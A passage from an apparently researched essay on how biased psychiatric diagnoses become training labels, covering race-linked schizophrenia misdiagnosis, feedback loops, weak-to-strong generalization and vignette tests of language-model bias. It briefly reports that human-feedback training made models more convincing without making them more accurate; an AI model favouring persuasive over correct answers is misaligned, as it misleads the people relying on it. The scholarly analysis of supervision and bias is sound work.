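The clinicians' records are the same in both clinics, with 133 more diagnoses in group A. The model removes this excess in one clinic but triples it to 400 in the other, which has many borderline patients. A model trained on perfect labels would have flagged 100 patients in each group there, so all 400 extra flags come from the label errors, and 240 of those patients do not have schizophrenia. A ward for people in their first psychotic episode is probably more like the clinic with many borderline patients, because its patients have short histories.

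The effect also depends on the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.90 corresponds to almost the same true probability in both groups, 0.87 and 0.89. A cut-off of 0.20 would flag everyone in group A, where the model's lowest prediction is 0.24, but in group B it would flag only patients whose true probability is at least 0.16. Low cut-offs are normal in systems that detect rare outcomes. Instead of using a cut-off, a hospital could show clinicians the predicted probability, which would pass on the original difference without enlarging it.

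### Removing race from the inputs

An obvious remedy is to delete race from the data before training. The model must then predict from x alone, so for each patient it learns an average of the two groups' error rates, weighted by how likely someone with those features is to belong to each group:

P(L=1 | x) = ā(x) + (1 − ā(x)) P(Y=1 | x), where ā(x) = P(A | x) a_A + P(B | x) a_B.

If the features contain no information about race and the groups are the same size, ā is 0.145 for everyone. The model then applies the same cut-off to both groups, at a true probability of about 0.42. But deleting race has spread the error across both groups without removing it, because the model now overestimates everyone's probability by more than it previously overestimated group B's.

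Deleting race from the model's inputs changes little if the remaining features predict it, even imperfectly. Suppose one patient's features imply an 80 per cent chance of being in group A, another's imply an 80 per cent chance of being in group B, and both patients have a true probability of schizophrenia of 0.40. The model predicts 0.52 for the first and 0.45 for the second, so it flags only the first, as it did when race was an input.

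*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) tested this idea on medical images. It first measured how easily a classifier could recognise a patient's group from the image, using the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen member of the group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Across eleven combinations of dataset and patient characteristic, the AUC ranged from 0.64 for telling men from women in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for the same task in chest X-rays. For telling white from non-white patients in chest X-rays, it was about 0.94 in one dataset and 0.95 in another.

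Jones and Glocker then relabelled a random quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. For each combination, they trained ten disease classifiers on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, and tested all of them on unaltered labels. Where the AUC for recognising the group was below 0.9, the altered labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the easier the mislabelled group was to recognise, the more accuracy fell for that group, while accuracy for the other group mostly did not fall.

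The errors in this experiment were missed diagnoses, the opposite of those in Cincinnati, but the same averaging explains the result. With b_g at 0.25 and no false positives, a cut-off of 0.5 on the label corresponds to a true probability of 0.67 in a group the model can recognise. If the model can't tell the groups apart and they are equally large, the average b is 0.125 and the corresponding true probability falls to 0.57, which is closer to the intended 0.5.

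Comparing across datasets like this has a weakness. All six combinations with an AUC above 0.9 came from chest X-rays, and the other five came from pictures of skin or eyes, so something else about the X-ray data could explain part of the pattern. Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem by varying how recognisable the group was within a single dataset. They removed the features that best predicted the protected characteristic one at a time, and altered the labels again after each removal. In a dataset used to predict high incomes, wrong labels for women did less damage as the remaining features predicted sex less well.

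Their comparisons between datasets agree with this. In the income data, the other features predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93. When 20 per cent of women's positive labels were changed to negative, the gap between the shares of truly positive men and women that the model recognised grew from 8 to 21 percentage points. In an employment dataset, where the features predicted ethnicity with an AUC of only 0.68, the same change left the gap at 5 points. When more labels were flipped in the employment data, the model also began to miss more positive cases in the advantaged group, as one would expect if it was averaging the errors over everyone.

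If only one group's labels are faulty, a developer could leave that group out of the training data. In the worked example, a model trained on group B alone would learn the 5 per cent error rate and apply it to everybody. Ceccon and colleagues found that, when 20 per cent of labels were flipped, leaving out the disadvantaged group narrowed the gap in six of eight cases, though most of the changes were no larger than the variation between training runs. The approach depends on the second assumption above, that people with the same features have the same chance of illness in both groups.

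The developer of a psychiatric model can check how much the other features reveal about race by training a second classifier to predict race from them. If that classifier does well, deleting race from the data will achieve little. The developer could also delete the features that reveal race, such as the patient's neighbourhood, but may lose information about the illness.

### When leaving a feature out helps

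Extra information can make a model worse at predicting the target, even when it improves predictions of the label. Training ignores only the information that doesn't help predict the label. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows this with an example about crime. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another offence, but the data record only arrests. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, and one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood will therefore rate that person as higher risk, which improves its predictions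 of arrests but worsens its predictions of offences.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that it is better to omit a feature if, among people who are alike in the other features, it goes up with the label but down with the target, or the reverse. This rule applies when the model's prediction is linear in that feature and performance is measured by squared error. A developer can calculate the feature's relationship with the label from the data, but usually has to assume its relationship with the target. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied the records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies, they had to simulate the offences people commit, because nobody observes them all. Whether to include the neighbourhood depended on how strongly they assumed it affected offending.

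An earlier diagnosis of schizophrenia is a feature much like an arrest record. In each of the two groups of 1,000 patients described earlier, 300 have schizophrenia. Clinicians record the diagnosis in 468 patients in group A and 335 in group B, so the chance that a diagnosed patient has schizophrenia is 64 per cent in group A and 90 per cent in group B. A model given the earlier diagnosis but not the patient's race must treat the diagnosis as equally good evidence in both groups.

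Now suppose other clinicians assess all these patients afresh, with the same error rates, and a developer trains a model to predict the second diagnosis from the first diagnosis and race. Deleting race would make the model less accurate about the illness for patients with an earlier diagnosis, but more accurate for the rest. With race included, the model gives patients with an earlier diagnosis a probability of 0.73 in group A and 0.90 in group B, correctly ranking group B higher. None of the patients without an earlier diagnosis is ill, because clinicians in this example never miss a case, but the new clinicians falsely diagnose 24 per cent of them in group A and 5 per cent in group B, and the model learns to predict those rates.

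### Systems that predict a recorded diagnosis

Researchers have built several models that are meant to predict the onset of schizophrenia but are trained on whether a diagnosis appears in the records. In Denmark, Lasse Hansen and colleagues built one using the hospital records of 24,449 patients aged 15 to 60, according to HealthDay's *Machine Learning May Predict Progression to Serious Mental Illness* (2025). Aarhus University's *AI may aid in the timely diagnosis of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* explains that the patients were in treatment for other, typically less severe conditions such as anxiety and depression. The day before each outpatient visit, the model estimated the chance that clinicians would record a first diagnosis of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder within five years.

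A version that predicted only schizophrenia had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.62 for bipolar disorder. The researchers flagged the 4 per cent of visits with the highest predicted risk of schizophrenia. These included 19.4 per cent of all visits that were followed by a schizophrenia diagnosis. Clinicians later recorded the diagnosis after 10.8 per cent of the flagged visits.

A system like this needs a cut-off far below one half, where small differences in label error matter more. Suppose clinicians falsely diagnosed 3 per cent of one group over five years and 1 per cent of another. A cut-off of 8 per cent on the predicted label would then mean a true probability of about 5 per cent in the first group and 7 per cent in the second. These rates are invented. The American findings on race are not evidence that Danish psychiatrists make the same mistakes.

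Columbia University's model comes closer to the American problem. In *A machine learning model for predicting diagnostic transition to schizophrenia*, Kashyap, Elhadad and colleagues used claims from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. Of 158,704 people with a history of psychosis, 13,437 (8.5 per cent) later received a schizophrenia diagnosis. The researchers trained a transformer, a type of neural network suited to sequences of events, to predict who would receive one, and it reached an AUC of 0.791.

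The change in diagnosis that this model predicts may depend on race. Strakowski and colleagues cite research suggesting that American clinicians are more likely to change a mood disorder diagnosis to schizophrenia over time when the patient is Black. If some of those changes are mistakes, a model that predicts diagnostic transitions well will predict the mistakes too. The Columbia researchers have not shown that this happens in their model.

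*Faculty Leverage Machine Learning for Early Detection of Mental Illness* (Cantor, 2025) reports that the best predictors in the Columbia model were patterns of healthcare use, such as frequent emergency visits, hospital stays and outpatient appointments. Steven Kushner, one of the researchers, thinks these patterns may reveal early signs that ordinary psychiatric assessments miss. He could well be right, because people who are becoming seriously ill end up in emergency rooms.

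But people who see more clinicians have more chances to be diagnosed, rightly or wrongly. If each visit carried an independent 1 per cent chance of a false diagnosis, 5 per cent of healthy people would have one after five visits and nearly 40 per cent after fifty. Frequent visits would then predict the label even if they had nothing to do with the illness. The Columbia team used a validated phenotype, a tested rule for deciding from the records who counts as having a disorder. Such a rule can reduce this problem, for example by requiring more than one recorded diagnosis, but clinicians may repeat the same mistake. Patterns of healthcare use may also reveal race if Black and white patients reach hospital by different routes. Removing race from the inputs would then help little.

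### Testing against the same diagnoses

Comparing a model's predictions with new patients' charts won't reveal errors that those charts share with the training data, even if each group is checked separately. In the worked example, clinicians have diagnosed 54 per cent of the patients in group A for whom the model predicts 0.54, and 43 per cent of those in group B for whom it predicts 0.43, so its predictions match the charts in both groups. A better model that predicted the true probability, 0.40, for all these patients would seem to underestimate schizophrenia by 14 percentage points in group A and 3 in group B when compared with the charts. An auditor who relied on the charts would conclude that the correct model was biased and less accurate, and would choose the wrong one. The same thing happens in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' arrest example, where the model that used the neighbourhood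 always did better when they tested it on arrests.

HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Based Prediction Tool Flags Psychotic and Bipolar Disorder Risk* describes a British model that estimates the six-year risk of a psychotic or bipolar disorder from health records. The model was well calibrated in data from several London boroughs, meaning that its predicted risks matched the recorded rates. A model that perfectly reproduced psychiatrists' errors would also be well calibrated, so this result doesn't help settle the English dispute over how many diagnoses in Black patients are correct.

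To measure the effect of faulty test labels, researchers need a better set for comparison. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, had both for breast tumours in the scans of 1,506 patients. Sixteen radiologists had produced one set of tumour outlines, and an automated system had produced another that was less accurate for younger women. The researchers scored segmentation models, which outline objects in images, by how well their outlines overlapped with the reference outline, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

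The researchers first trained a model on the radiologists' outlines. Judged by those outlines, it scored 0.770 for women aged 55 or over and 0.730 for women aged 40 or under, a gap of 0.040. The gap was 0.056 when the same model was judged by the automated outlines. These faulty labels therefore exaggerated the model's bias by 40 per cent, though the paper warns that faulty labels can also mask poor performance.

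Biased test labels can make a model look worse or better than it is, depending on what the model has learned. This model had learned from good labels, so where it outlined a young woman's tumour correctly and the automated system had not, the test counted its correct answer as a mistake. A model trained on the automated outlines would tend to make the same mistakes as the test labels, and the test would count those mistakes as correct. A model trained and tested on chart diagnoses is in the same position, so one should expect the test to hide its errors. For segmentation, this is an inference, because Parikh and colleagues tested the model they trained on automated outlines only against the radiologists' work.

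That model's gap between older and younger women was 0.066, or 66 per cent wider than the first model's. One would expect the gap to widen, but the size of the increase is uncertain. In another experiment, Parikh and colleagues replaced some of the older women's outlines with automated ones that experts had already judged to be good. They report no meaningful effect, yet the gap rose to 0.057. If an unimportant change can move the gap that far, some of the increase to 0.066 may also be chance. Label error can't fully explain the age gap, since a gap remained when the model learned from the radiologists. Younger women's tumours were larger on average and varied more in size.

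Testing a model at other hospitals is a stricter check, but it detects only some kinds of label error. The Danish researchers kept two hospital sites out of the training data. The AUC of their combined model for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder fell from 0.70 on the training data to 0.64 at those sites, perhaps partly because clinicians there diagnose differently. Columbia's model had a higher AUC, 0.763, among people with commercial insurance, which shows that it did not merely learn the quirks of Medicaid records. But if psychiatrists across the country make the same mistakes, a model that has learned those mistakes will do well across the country too, because the test labels also contain them.

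The same caution applies to comparisons between groups. Columbia's model was more accurate overall for women than for men but less sensitive, so it missed a larger share of the women who later received the diagnosis. NewYork-Presbyterian's *AI Model May Help Predict Onset of Schizophrenia After Early Psychosis* describes this result as more false negatives. Shalmali Joshi, another of the researchers, warns there that models can reflect the biases of the system they are built from. But these false negatives include only people whom clinicians later diagnosed. If clinicians never diagnosed some women who had schizophrenia, the comparison would count the model as correct whenever it missed them too.

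The Columbia team is also having three clinicians review each patient's chart. If the reviewers can see the earlier diagnosis and the patient's race, all three may repeat the original clinicians' mistake, and the review would not reveal the label error.

### How an old diagnosis becomes a new label

So far the labels have been fixed, but in a working hospital a mistaken diagnosis could help produce the next one. Suppose a clinician records schizophrenia in a patient with bipolar disorder, and a model that uses this record as an input gives the patient a high score for schizophrenia. The next clinician sees the chart and the score and diagnoses schizophrenia again. The developer then adds this diagnosis to the training data as if it were independent of the first.

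Models are known to use past clinical judgments as inputs. The Danish model used past psychiatric diagnoses, drugs and clinical notes, and the notes were the most informative. The researchers left out all visits after a first diagnosis of schizophrenia, so that diagnosis could not serve as an input. But a psychiatrist who suspects schizophrenia may write about voices or prescribe an antipsychotic months before recording the diagnosis. The Danish team acknowledges that models using text may pick up suspicions that clinicians already have. The psychiatrist might then mistake a prediction based on their own suspicion for independent evidence.

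The evidence that an old diagnosis influences the next clinician is weaker. Strakowski and colleagues raised the possibility that recording schizoaffective disorder in a patient with a mood disorder would make a later change to schizophrenia more likely. Their results suggest that clinicians don't simply copy earlier diagnoses, since the structured interviewers often disagreed with the ward psychiatrists despite knowing the working diagnosis.

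None of these studies shows that a model's score changes what clinicians diagnose. The NewYork-Presbyterian study describes the chart reviews as essential before any clinical use, and the Danish results come from past records, so neither study could measure this effect. In an invented example, the model flags patients with a true probability of 0.40 in group A but not in group B. The flag might lead clinicians to raise their false-positive label rate in group A from 24 to 34 per cent. In group B, the absence of a flag might reassure clinicians, so that they would now miss 10 per cent of real cases.

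| | Before clinicians see the flags | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded with schizophrenia, group A | 54% | 60% |
| Recorded with schizophrenia, group B | 43% | 39% |
| Charts that agree with the model, group A | 54% | 60% |
| Charts that agree with the model, group B | 57% | 61% |

The gap between the groups has nearly doubled, from 11 to 21 percentage points, although the patients are the same. A developer who retrained the model on the new records would get more extreme predictions. The model would also appear more accurate, even though the diagnoses have got worse, because clinicians who follow its flags record diagnoses that match its predictions.

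The loop would not necessarily spread to other patients. In this example, people in group A with a true probability of 0.10 never receive a flag, so clinicians have no new reason to misdiagnose them. Clinicians might also respond to a flag by examining the patient more carefully. The Danish researchers suggest giving flagged patients a focused diagnostic interview, and switching the model off for a long period if the interview finds no symptoms of either disorder. This could lower the false-positive rate if the interview is accurate. In Cincinnati, however, structured interviews produced the same excess of schizophrenia diagnoses in Black men as ordinary care.

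Records can also accumulate errors without any model. The Danish label depends on the first recorded diagnosis, so it would stay positive even if a later psychiatrist withdrew it. Suppose three clinicians in turn assess a patient who doesn't have schizophrenia, each with the error rates from the worked example and without consulting the others. The chance that at least one records schizophrenia is 56 per cent in group A and 14 per cent in group B. Real clinicians read one another's notes, so the false diagnoses would probably be concentrated in fewer patients, but those patients would find it harder to get the diagnosis removed.

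A hospital could test for this feedback loop by showing clinicians the score for a random half of patients, then having experts who know neither the score nor the patient's race diagnose a sample from each half. If high-scoring patients received more false diagnoses when clinicians saw the score than when they didn't, the score would be the cause. Even without this trial, the hospital can record which diagnoses clinicians made after seeing a score, so that a developer can leave them out of the next training set.

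## Whether a model can be more accurate than the experts who taught it

Models trained on experts' judgments are sometimes more accurate than the experts. The usual explanation is that experts' mistakes are scattered while the truth follows a simpler pattern, so a model fitted to many judgments learns the pattern rather than the mistakes. If this held for psychiatric diagnoses, a developer could train a good model on charts containing misdiagnoses without knowing which diagnoses were wrong.

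*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) gave an early demonstration that a model can be more accurate than the experts it imitates. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear formula that predicted that person's ratings of 861 patients from 11 scores. Goldberg did not use the patients' diagnoses to fit the formulas, yet 25 of the 29 formulas matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnoses was 0.28 for the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas. Goldberg's explanation is that people are inconsistent. A tired psychologist may rate the same scores differently from one day to the next, whereas a formula always gives the same answer.

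Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A formula fitted to that average did no better (0.33), presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error. But a linear formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves using the same 11 scores reached 0.46. So the psychologists probably shared some mistakes about what the scores meant, which averaging could not remove. Goldberg quotes a warning from 1965 that if judges have "common misconceptions", a formula built from their judgments will weight the information wrongly too.

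The diagnoses in this study also came from hospital and clinic records. If the psychologists had the same bias as the hospitals and clinics, the study would have counted that bias as accuracy.

### When errors average out

Suppose each clinician misdiagnoses any patient with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If nine clinicians vote on one patient, the majority is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. A chart usually holds only one clinician's diagnosis, but a model can get the same benefit by pooling similar patients. If nine patients with the same features all have schizophrenia and each sees a different clinician, a model that follows the majority of their labels is also wrong about 2 per cent of the time. With hundreds of such patients, it is almost never wrong.

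Majority voting works for any error rate below one half. Above one half, the majority is usually wrong, and adding votes makes that more likely. Accuracy is also limited when patients with the same features have different illnesses. If 70 per cent of them have schizophrenia, a model that gives them all the same diagnosis can be correct for at most 70 per cent of them.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in chess. A model they trained on game transcripts sometimes played better than every player in its training data. Low-temperature sampling made this possible. With this method, the model mostly picks the move it rates most probable instead of picking moves about as often as the players did. This resembles a majority vote, and it drops blunders that only a few players would make. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used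 simulated experts and found that diversity in the training data helps a model surpass its sources. But diversity can cancel a mistake only if some of the experts don't make it, and Metzl's history suggests that psychiatrists may make the same mistakes as each other.

Suppose clinicians score how clearly a patient's psychosis has outlasted the mood episodes, from 0 to 100, and that patients above 60 have schizophrenia. Clinicians use the correct threshold of 60 for group B but 40 for group A, where one in five patients scores between 40 and 60. For a random 20 per cent of patients in both groups, they also record the opposite of what their threshold implies. The table gives the share of patients whom clinicians misdiagnose, and the share that a model would misdiagnose if it had plenty of records and always gave the diagnosis that most similar patients received.

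| Patients | Clinicians' errors | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Group B | 20% | 0% |
| Group A, score below 40 or above 60 | 20% | 0% |
| Group A, score between 40 and 60 | 80% | 100% |
| Group A, all patients | 32% | 20% |

The model is more accurate than the clinicians in both groups, but the accuracy gap between the groups has grown from 12 to 20 percentage points. All of the model's remaining errors are false diagnoses in group A. The clinicians' random errors had spared a fifth of the group A patients between 40 and 60 from a false diagnosis. The model doesn't make those random errors, so it misdiagnoses all of these patients.

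The error rate therefore has to be below one half for each kind of patient, not just on average. The correct rule is also only slightly simpler than the biased rule, with one threshold instead of two, so a model flexible enough to diagnose schizophrenia can easily learn either.

### Which errors a model can copy

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors pass from a supervisor to a student, meaning the model that learns from the supervisor's labels. Their simplest case is a linear student that fits fixed features by least squares. The supervisor's error splits into a part I that the student's features can represent and a part F that they can't. Measured as mean squared error, the two results are

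supervisor's error = I + F,

student's error = I + A,

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student inherits I in full and filters out F, so it beats its supervisor only if F is larger than A. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with the same average error of 5 produce a student with an error of 3 or of 6, depending on how much of their error the student can represent.

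A lower threshold for one group belongs to I whenever the features reveal the group, which fits Jones and Glocker's results with medical images.

Adding more supervisors does not expose an error they all make. Each label is the truth plus the supervisor's error, so adding some quantity to the truth and subtracting it from every error leaves the labels unchanged. A shared error therefore can't be detected from how the supervisors disagree. Li and Cai conclude that a developer needs some correct labels to decide how much to trust each supervisor. The number required can be fairly small because it depends on how the candidate students differ, not on how many features they use. But these correct labels only help the developer choose among supervisors. If all the supervisors make exactly the same error, any weighted average of their labels contains it.

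### Strong models with weak supervisors

Neural networks are not linear, and large ones arrive with a great deal of prior learning. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether this helps them rise above poor labels. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used small models to stand in for the people. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was

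gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students were nearly always more accurate than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks they recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles they recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, but over 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size. They did worst at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, usually recovering about 10 per cent.

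The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the accuracy gap on the language tasks, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking against correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that long training makes a strong model overfit to weak labels.

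More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues also added a term to the training loss that favoured confident predictions by the student, even when these contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent.

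These supervisors made mistakes because they were small models with limited ability. A psychiatrist who gives a Black man's mania too little weight makes a different kind of mistake. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues held the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of error. They started with simple linear classifiers answering science questions:

| Errors in the labels | What the student learned |
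|---|---|
| Random flips | Accuracy well above that of the labels |
| Errors of a supervisor using some of the student's own features | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| The second kind with random flips added | Accuracy close to the supervisor's before the flips |

The last row is closest to a hospital database, where clinicians make both careless and systematic mistakes. The student removed the random flips but kept the supervisor's own errors.

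The researchers then trained language models on labels that were wrong for the longest questions, a very simple kind of error. The students fitted these errors much faster than they fitted the errors of a weak model. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, and students recovered 0.2 per cent of the gap on average, or 4.6 per cent with the confidence term. Psychiatric notes that hint at the coming diagnosis may have some of this effect.

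### Supervisors with a systematic bias

More recent work has looked at supervisors that do worse on one group. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, trained weak supervisors on pictures in which a misleading clue usually gave the right answer. In one dataset, the background matched the type of bird in all but 5 per cent of the pictures. A supervisor trained on such pictures tends to rely on the background and mislabel the exceptions.

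Students were still more accurate than these supervisors when their own pictures contained the same small share of exceptions, but their advantage shrank as the researchers raised that share towards one half. A plausible reason is that supervisors that were bad at exceptions had labelled every added one. Developers often try to make a model fairer by adding records from an underrepresented group, and this result suggests that doing so can backfire if that group's labels are worse.

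Liu and colleagues improved the results by retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, with a penalty that is less sensitive to wrong labels. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. But when the supervisor was biased and the student's pictures were balanced, the method worked partly by discarding exceptions. It would do little to correct errors caused by a lower diagnostic threshold. In the table of two thresholds, clinicians give the same label to 80 per cent of similar patients whether that label is right or wrong, so a model trained on the charts would be just as confident about group A's false diagnoses as about real cases.

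The supervisors in this study were biased because they had seen few examples of one group, not because that group's labels were wrong. Theoretical results for biased labels are less encouraging. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that when a model's original training data and its weak labels are both biased, mixing the two does not in general lead to the right answer, however much data there is. According to *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025), a student model trained on the judgments of a partly debiased teacher may amplify the teacher's remaining bias.

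Systematic errors also enter chatbots through the people who rate their answers. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which training on human feedback made language models more convincing but not more accurate. Presumably raters who could not check an answer rewarded the one that sounded right. Hiring more raters would not help if most people are persuaded by the same things. A model learns this bias toward a kind of answer in the same way it learns a bias about a group of people.

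Methods for learning from weak supervisors have improved. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which nine AI agents worked on the problem. On a set of chatbot comparisons, two of the researchers had spent a week tuning older methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap, while the agents recovered 97 per cent in five days. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78 per cent, estimated how the supervisor's error rates varied from case to case and corrected the labels using the strong model's own predictions.

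The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score based on correct labels, a resource that psychiatry lacks. When the researchers tried the 78 per cent method on a larger commercial model, it produced no gain beyond chance variation. They think this was because the strong model's own opinions were too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that better questioning would have drawn out more.

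### Drawing out what a model already knows

That explanation relies on another argument by Burns and colleagues. A large language model was trained on so much text that it may already represent the right answer. The labels then only have to indicate which question the model should answer, and faulty labels might do that well enough.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used no human labels. Their algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It also enforces simple logical rules, such as that two different answers to a sum can't both be right. The researchers then trained the model on these labels. On tests of mathematics and common misconceptions, it did as well as a model trained on correct labels. At judging which chatbot answer was more helpful and harmless, it did better than a model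 trained on human ratings. It also correctly identified whether a man or a woman had written a blog post 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for human judges.

The last result is both encouraging and worrying for psychiatry. A model that can recognise a writer's sex from a blog post may also recognise a patient's race from clinical notes, and could then apply a different diagnostic threshold to each racial group.

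Wen, Ankner and colleagues also built a task on which the method was bound to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than guessing. It could surely identify which poems mentioned the sun, but nothing in the task indicated that this was the criterion.

Canavan and colleagues found that such methods often settle on whichever idea is most prominent in the model. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods they tested produced labels that followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. In mathematics problems, adding a remark that a character agreed with one of the answers lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to their labels for political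 opinions, which have no correct answer, as to their labels for sums. They did not test methods that retrain the whole model, which may do better. They warn that a failure could go unnoticed where nobody has correct labels to check against.

In psychiatry, the model would have to distinguish "this patient has schizophrenia" from "a psychiatrist would diagnose schizophrenia in this patient". Labels that follow the second idea are as consistent as labels that follow the first, because clinicians who use a lower threshold for Black men do so regularly. The second idea may even be more prominent, because most of the text about schizophrenia in a language model's pretraining data concerns people whom clinicians had diagnosed with it. That text includes the decades of articles in which Metzl found Black patients linked to aggression. In OpenAI's experiments, by contrast, the pretraining data contained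 mostly sound answers to questions like those in the tests, and Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made their results too optimistic.

It is still reasonable to argue that a model could be more accurate than the experts who taught it. Its training text also includes the diagnostic manual's rule about timing and many accounts of illnesses that clinicians followed for years. A model might apply the rule more consistently than a busy psychiatrist does, but it could only apply it to what somebody wrote down. In Cincinnati, the structured interviewers recorded far fewer periods of recovery in Black men with mood disorders than the blinded experts did. A model that followed the manual perfectly, using only the interviewers' answers, would still diagnose schizophrenia in some of these men.

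A model could avoid some of this history by learning from material that contains no diagnoses. Burns and colleagues tried something similar with two image models that had first learned from unlabelled pictures. A weaker model that was right 56.6 per cent of the time then supplied labels for a short final stage of training. The better of the two image models reached 64.2 per cent, against 74.9 per cent when trained on correct labels. It therefore closed about 42 per cent of the gap between the weaker model's accuracy and 74.9 per cent, without having seen correct labels at any stage. A psychiatric equivalent would first learn from dated symptoms, admissions and prescriptions, though these records would still lack whatever clinicians failed to ask about or write down.

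Faulty labels may also be useful as a first stage of training. On a selection of language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on weak labels, then used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the model's internal activity. The classifier was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent without the first stage and 82 per cent when the whole model was trained on correct labels. They relate this to a finding that models trained on biased labels can give very biased answers while still clearly representing the intended concept internally. A developer could try the same with psychiatric charts, using the recorded diagnoses for the first stage and race-blinded consensus diagnoses for the second. The second set would need to include enough Black patients with mood disorders, because the two kinds of label are most likely to differ for them.

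## What language models do with race and with clinicians' notes

Developers fitted the Danish and Columbia models to diagnosis codes, but a hospital can ask a general-purpose language model for a diagnosis without doing so. The language model could still treat Black and white patients differently in two ways. It could respond to the patient's race, if the case history states or implies it. It could also rely on judgments a clinician has written down, such as a remark that the patient is hostile or that the voices never stop. Deleting race from the history would leave those remarks in place.

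### Changing the race in a case history

Researchers usually test whether a patient's race affects a model's answers by using vignettes, which are short invented case histories. They give the model the same vignette several times, changing only the patient's race, and compare the answers.

*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) applied this method to ten psychiatric cases covering five diagnoses. Each case had one version that left out race, one that implied the patient was African American and one that stated it. Four models (Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Llama 3) answered every version, giving 120 answers. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the answers and found little bias in the diagnoses. But the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was African American.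 NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least.

This is mildly reassuring about diagnosis, but ten cases are very few. If stating race changed a model's diagnosis in 10 per cent of such cases, a set of ten would show no change about a third of the time. The total of 120 also means that each model answered each version only once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of race from a model's variation between runs. That matters more for the treatment plans, since a model is likely to word a long plan differently each time.

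A much larger experiment found big differences in diagnosis. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,152 vignettes to ten models from five developers. Half described clear cases of anorexia, and the other half were vague enough to suggest other diagnoses, most often depression. The first sentence or two gave the patient's sex, race, age, income, command of English and type of area. The models had to reply with a single diagnosis and no explanation.

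In the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whatever the patient's race. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 62 per cent of Black patients, 71 per cent of Latino patients and 25 per cent of white patients. The adjusted odds ratio between Black and white patients was 6.09 (interval 5.13 to 7.24). The abstract describes this as "over 6 times more likely", but the models diagnosed depression about two and a half times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

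The averages also hide a strange difference between men and women. In 720 answers, none of the ten models diagnosed depression in a white woman, so all the white patients with this diagnosis were men. About half of the white men in the study received it. When the analysis let the effect of race differ by sex, Black men had lower odds of a depression diagnosis than white men (odds ratio 0.48). The higher rate among Black patients therefore came entirely from women, about nine in ten of whom must have received the diagnosis.

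Race and sex alone seem unlikely to have caused this result. The ten models agreed only moderately on the ambiguous cases overall, but they were unanimous about white women. A mistake in assembling the vignettes that gave some groups different clinical text would produce this pattern. McCalla and colleagues state that the text was identical within each matched pair, and they have published all the vignettes, so another team could check. Until someone does, the size of the effect deserves some caution.

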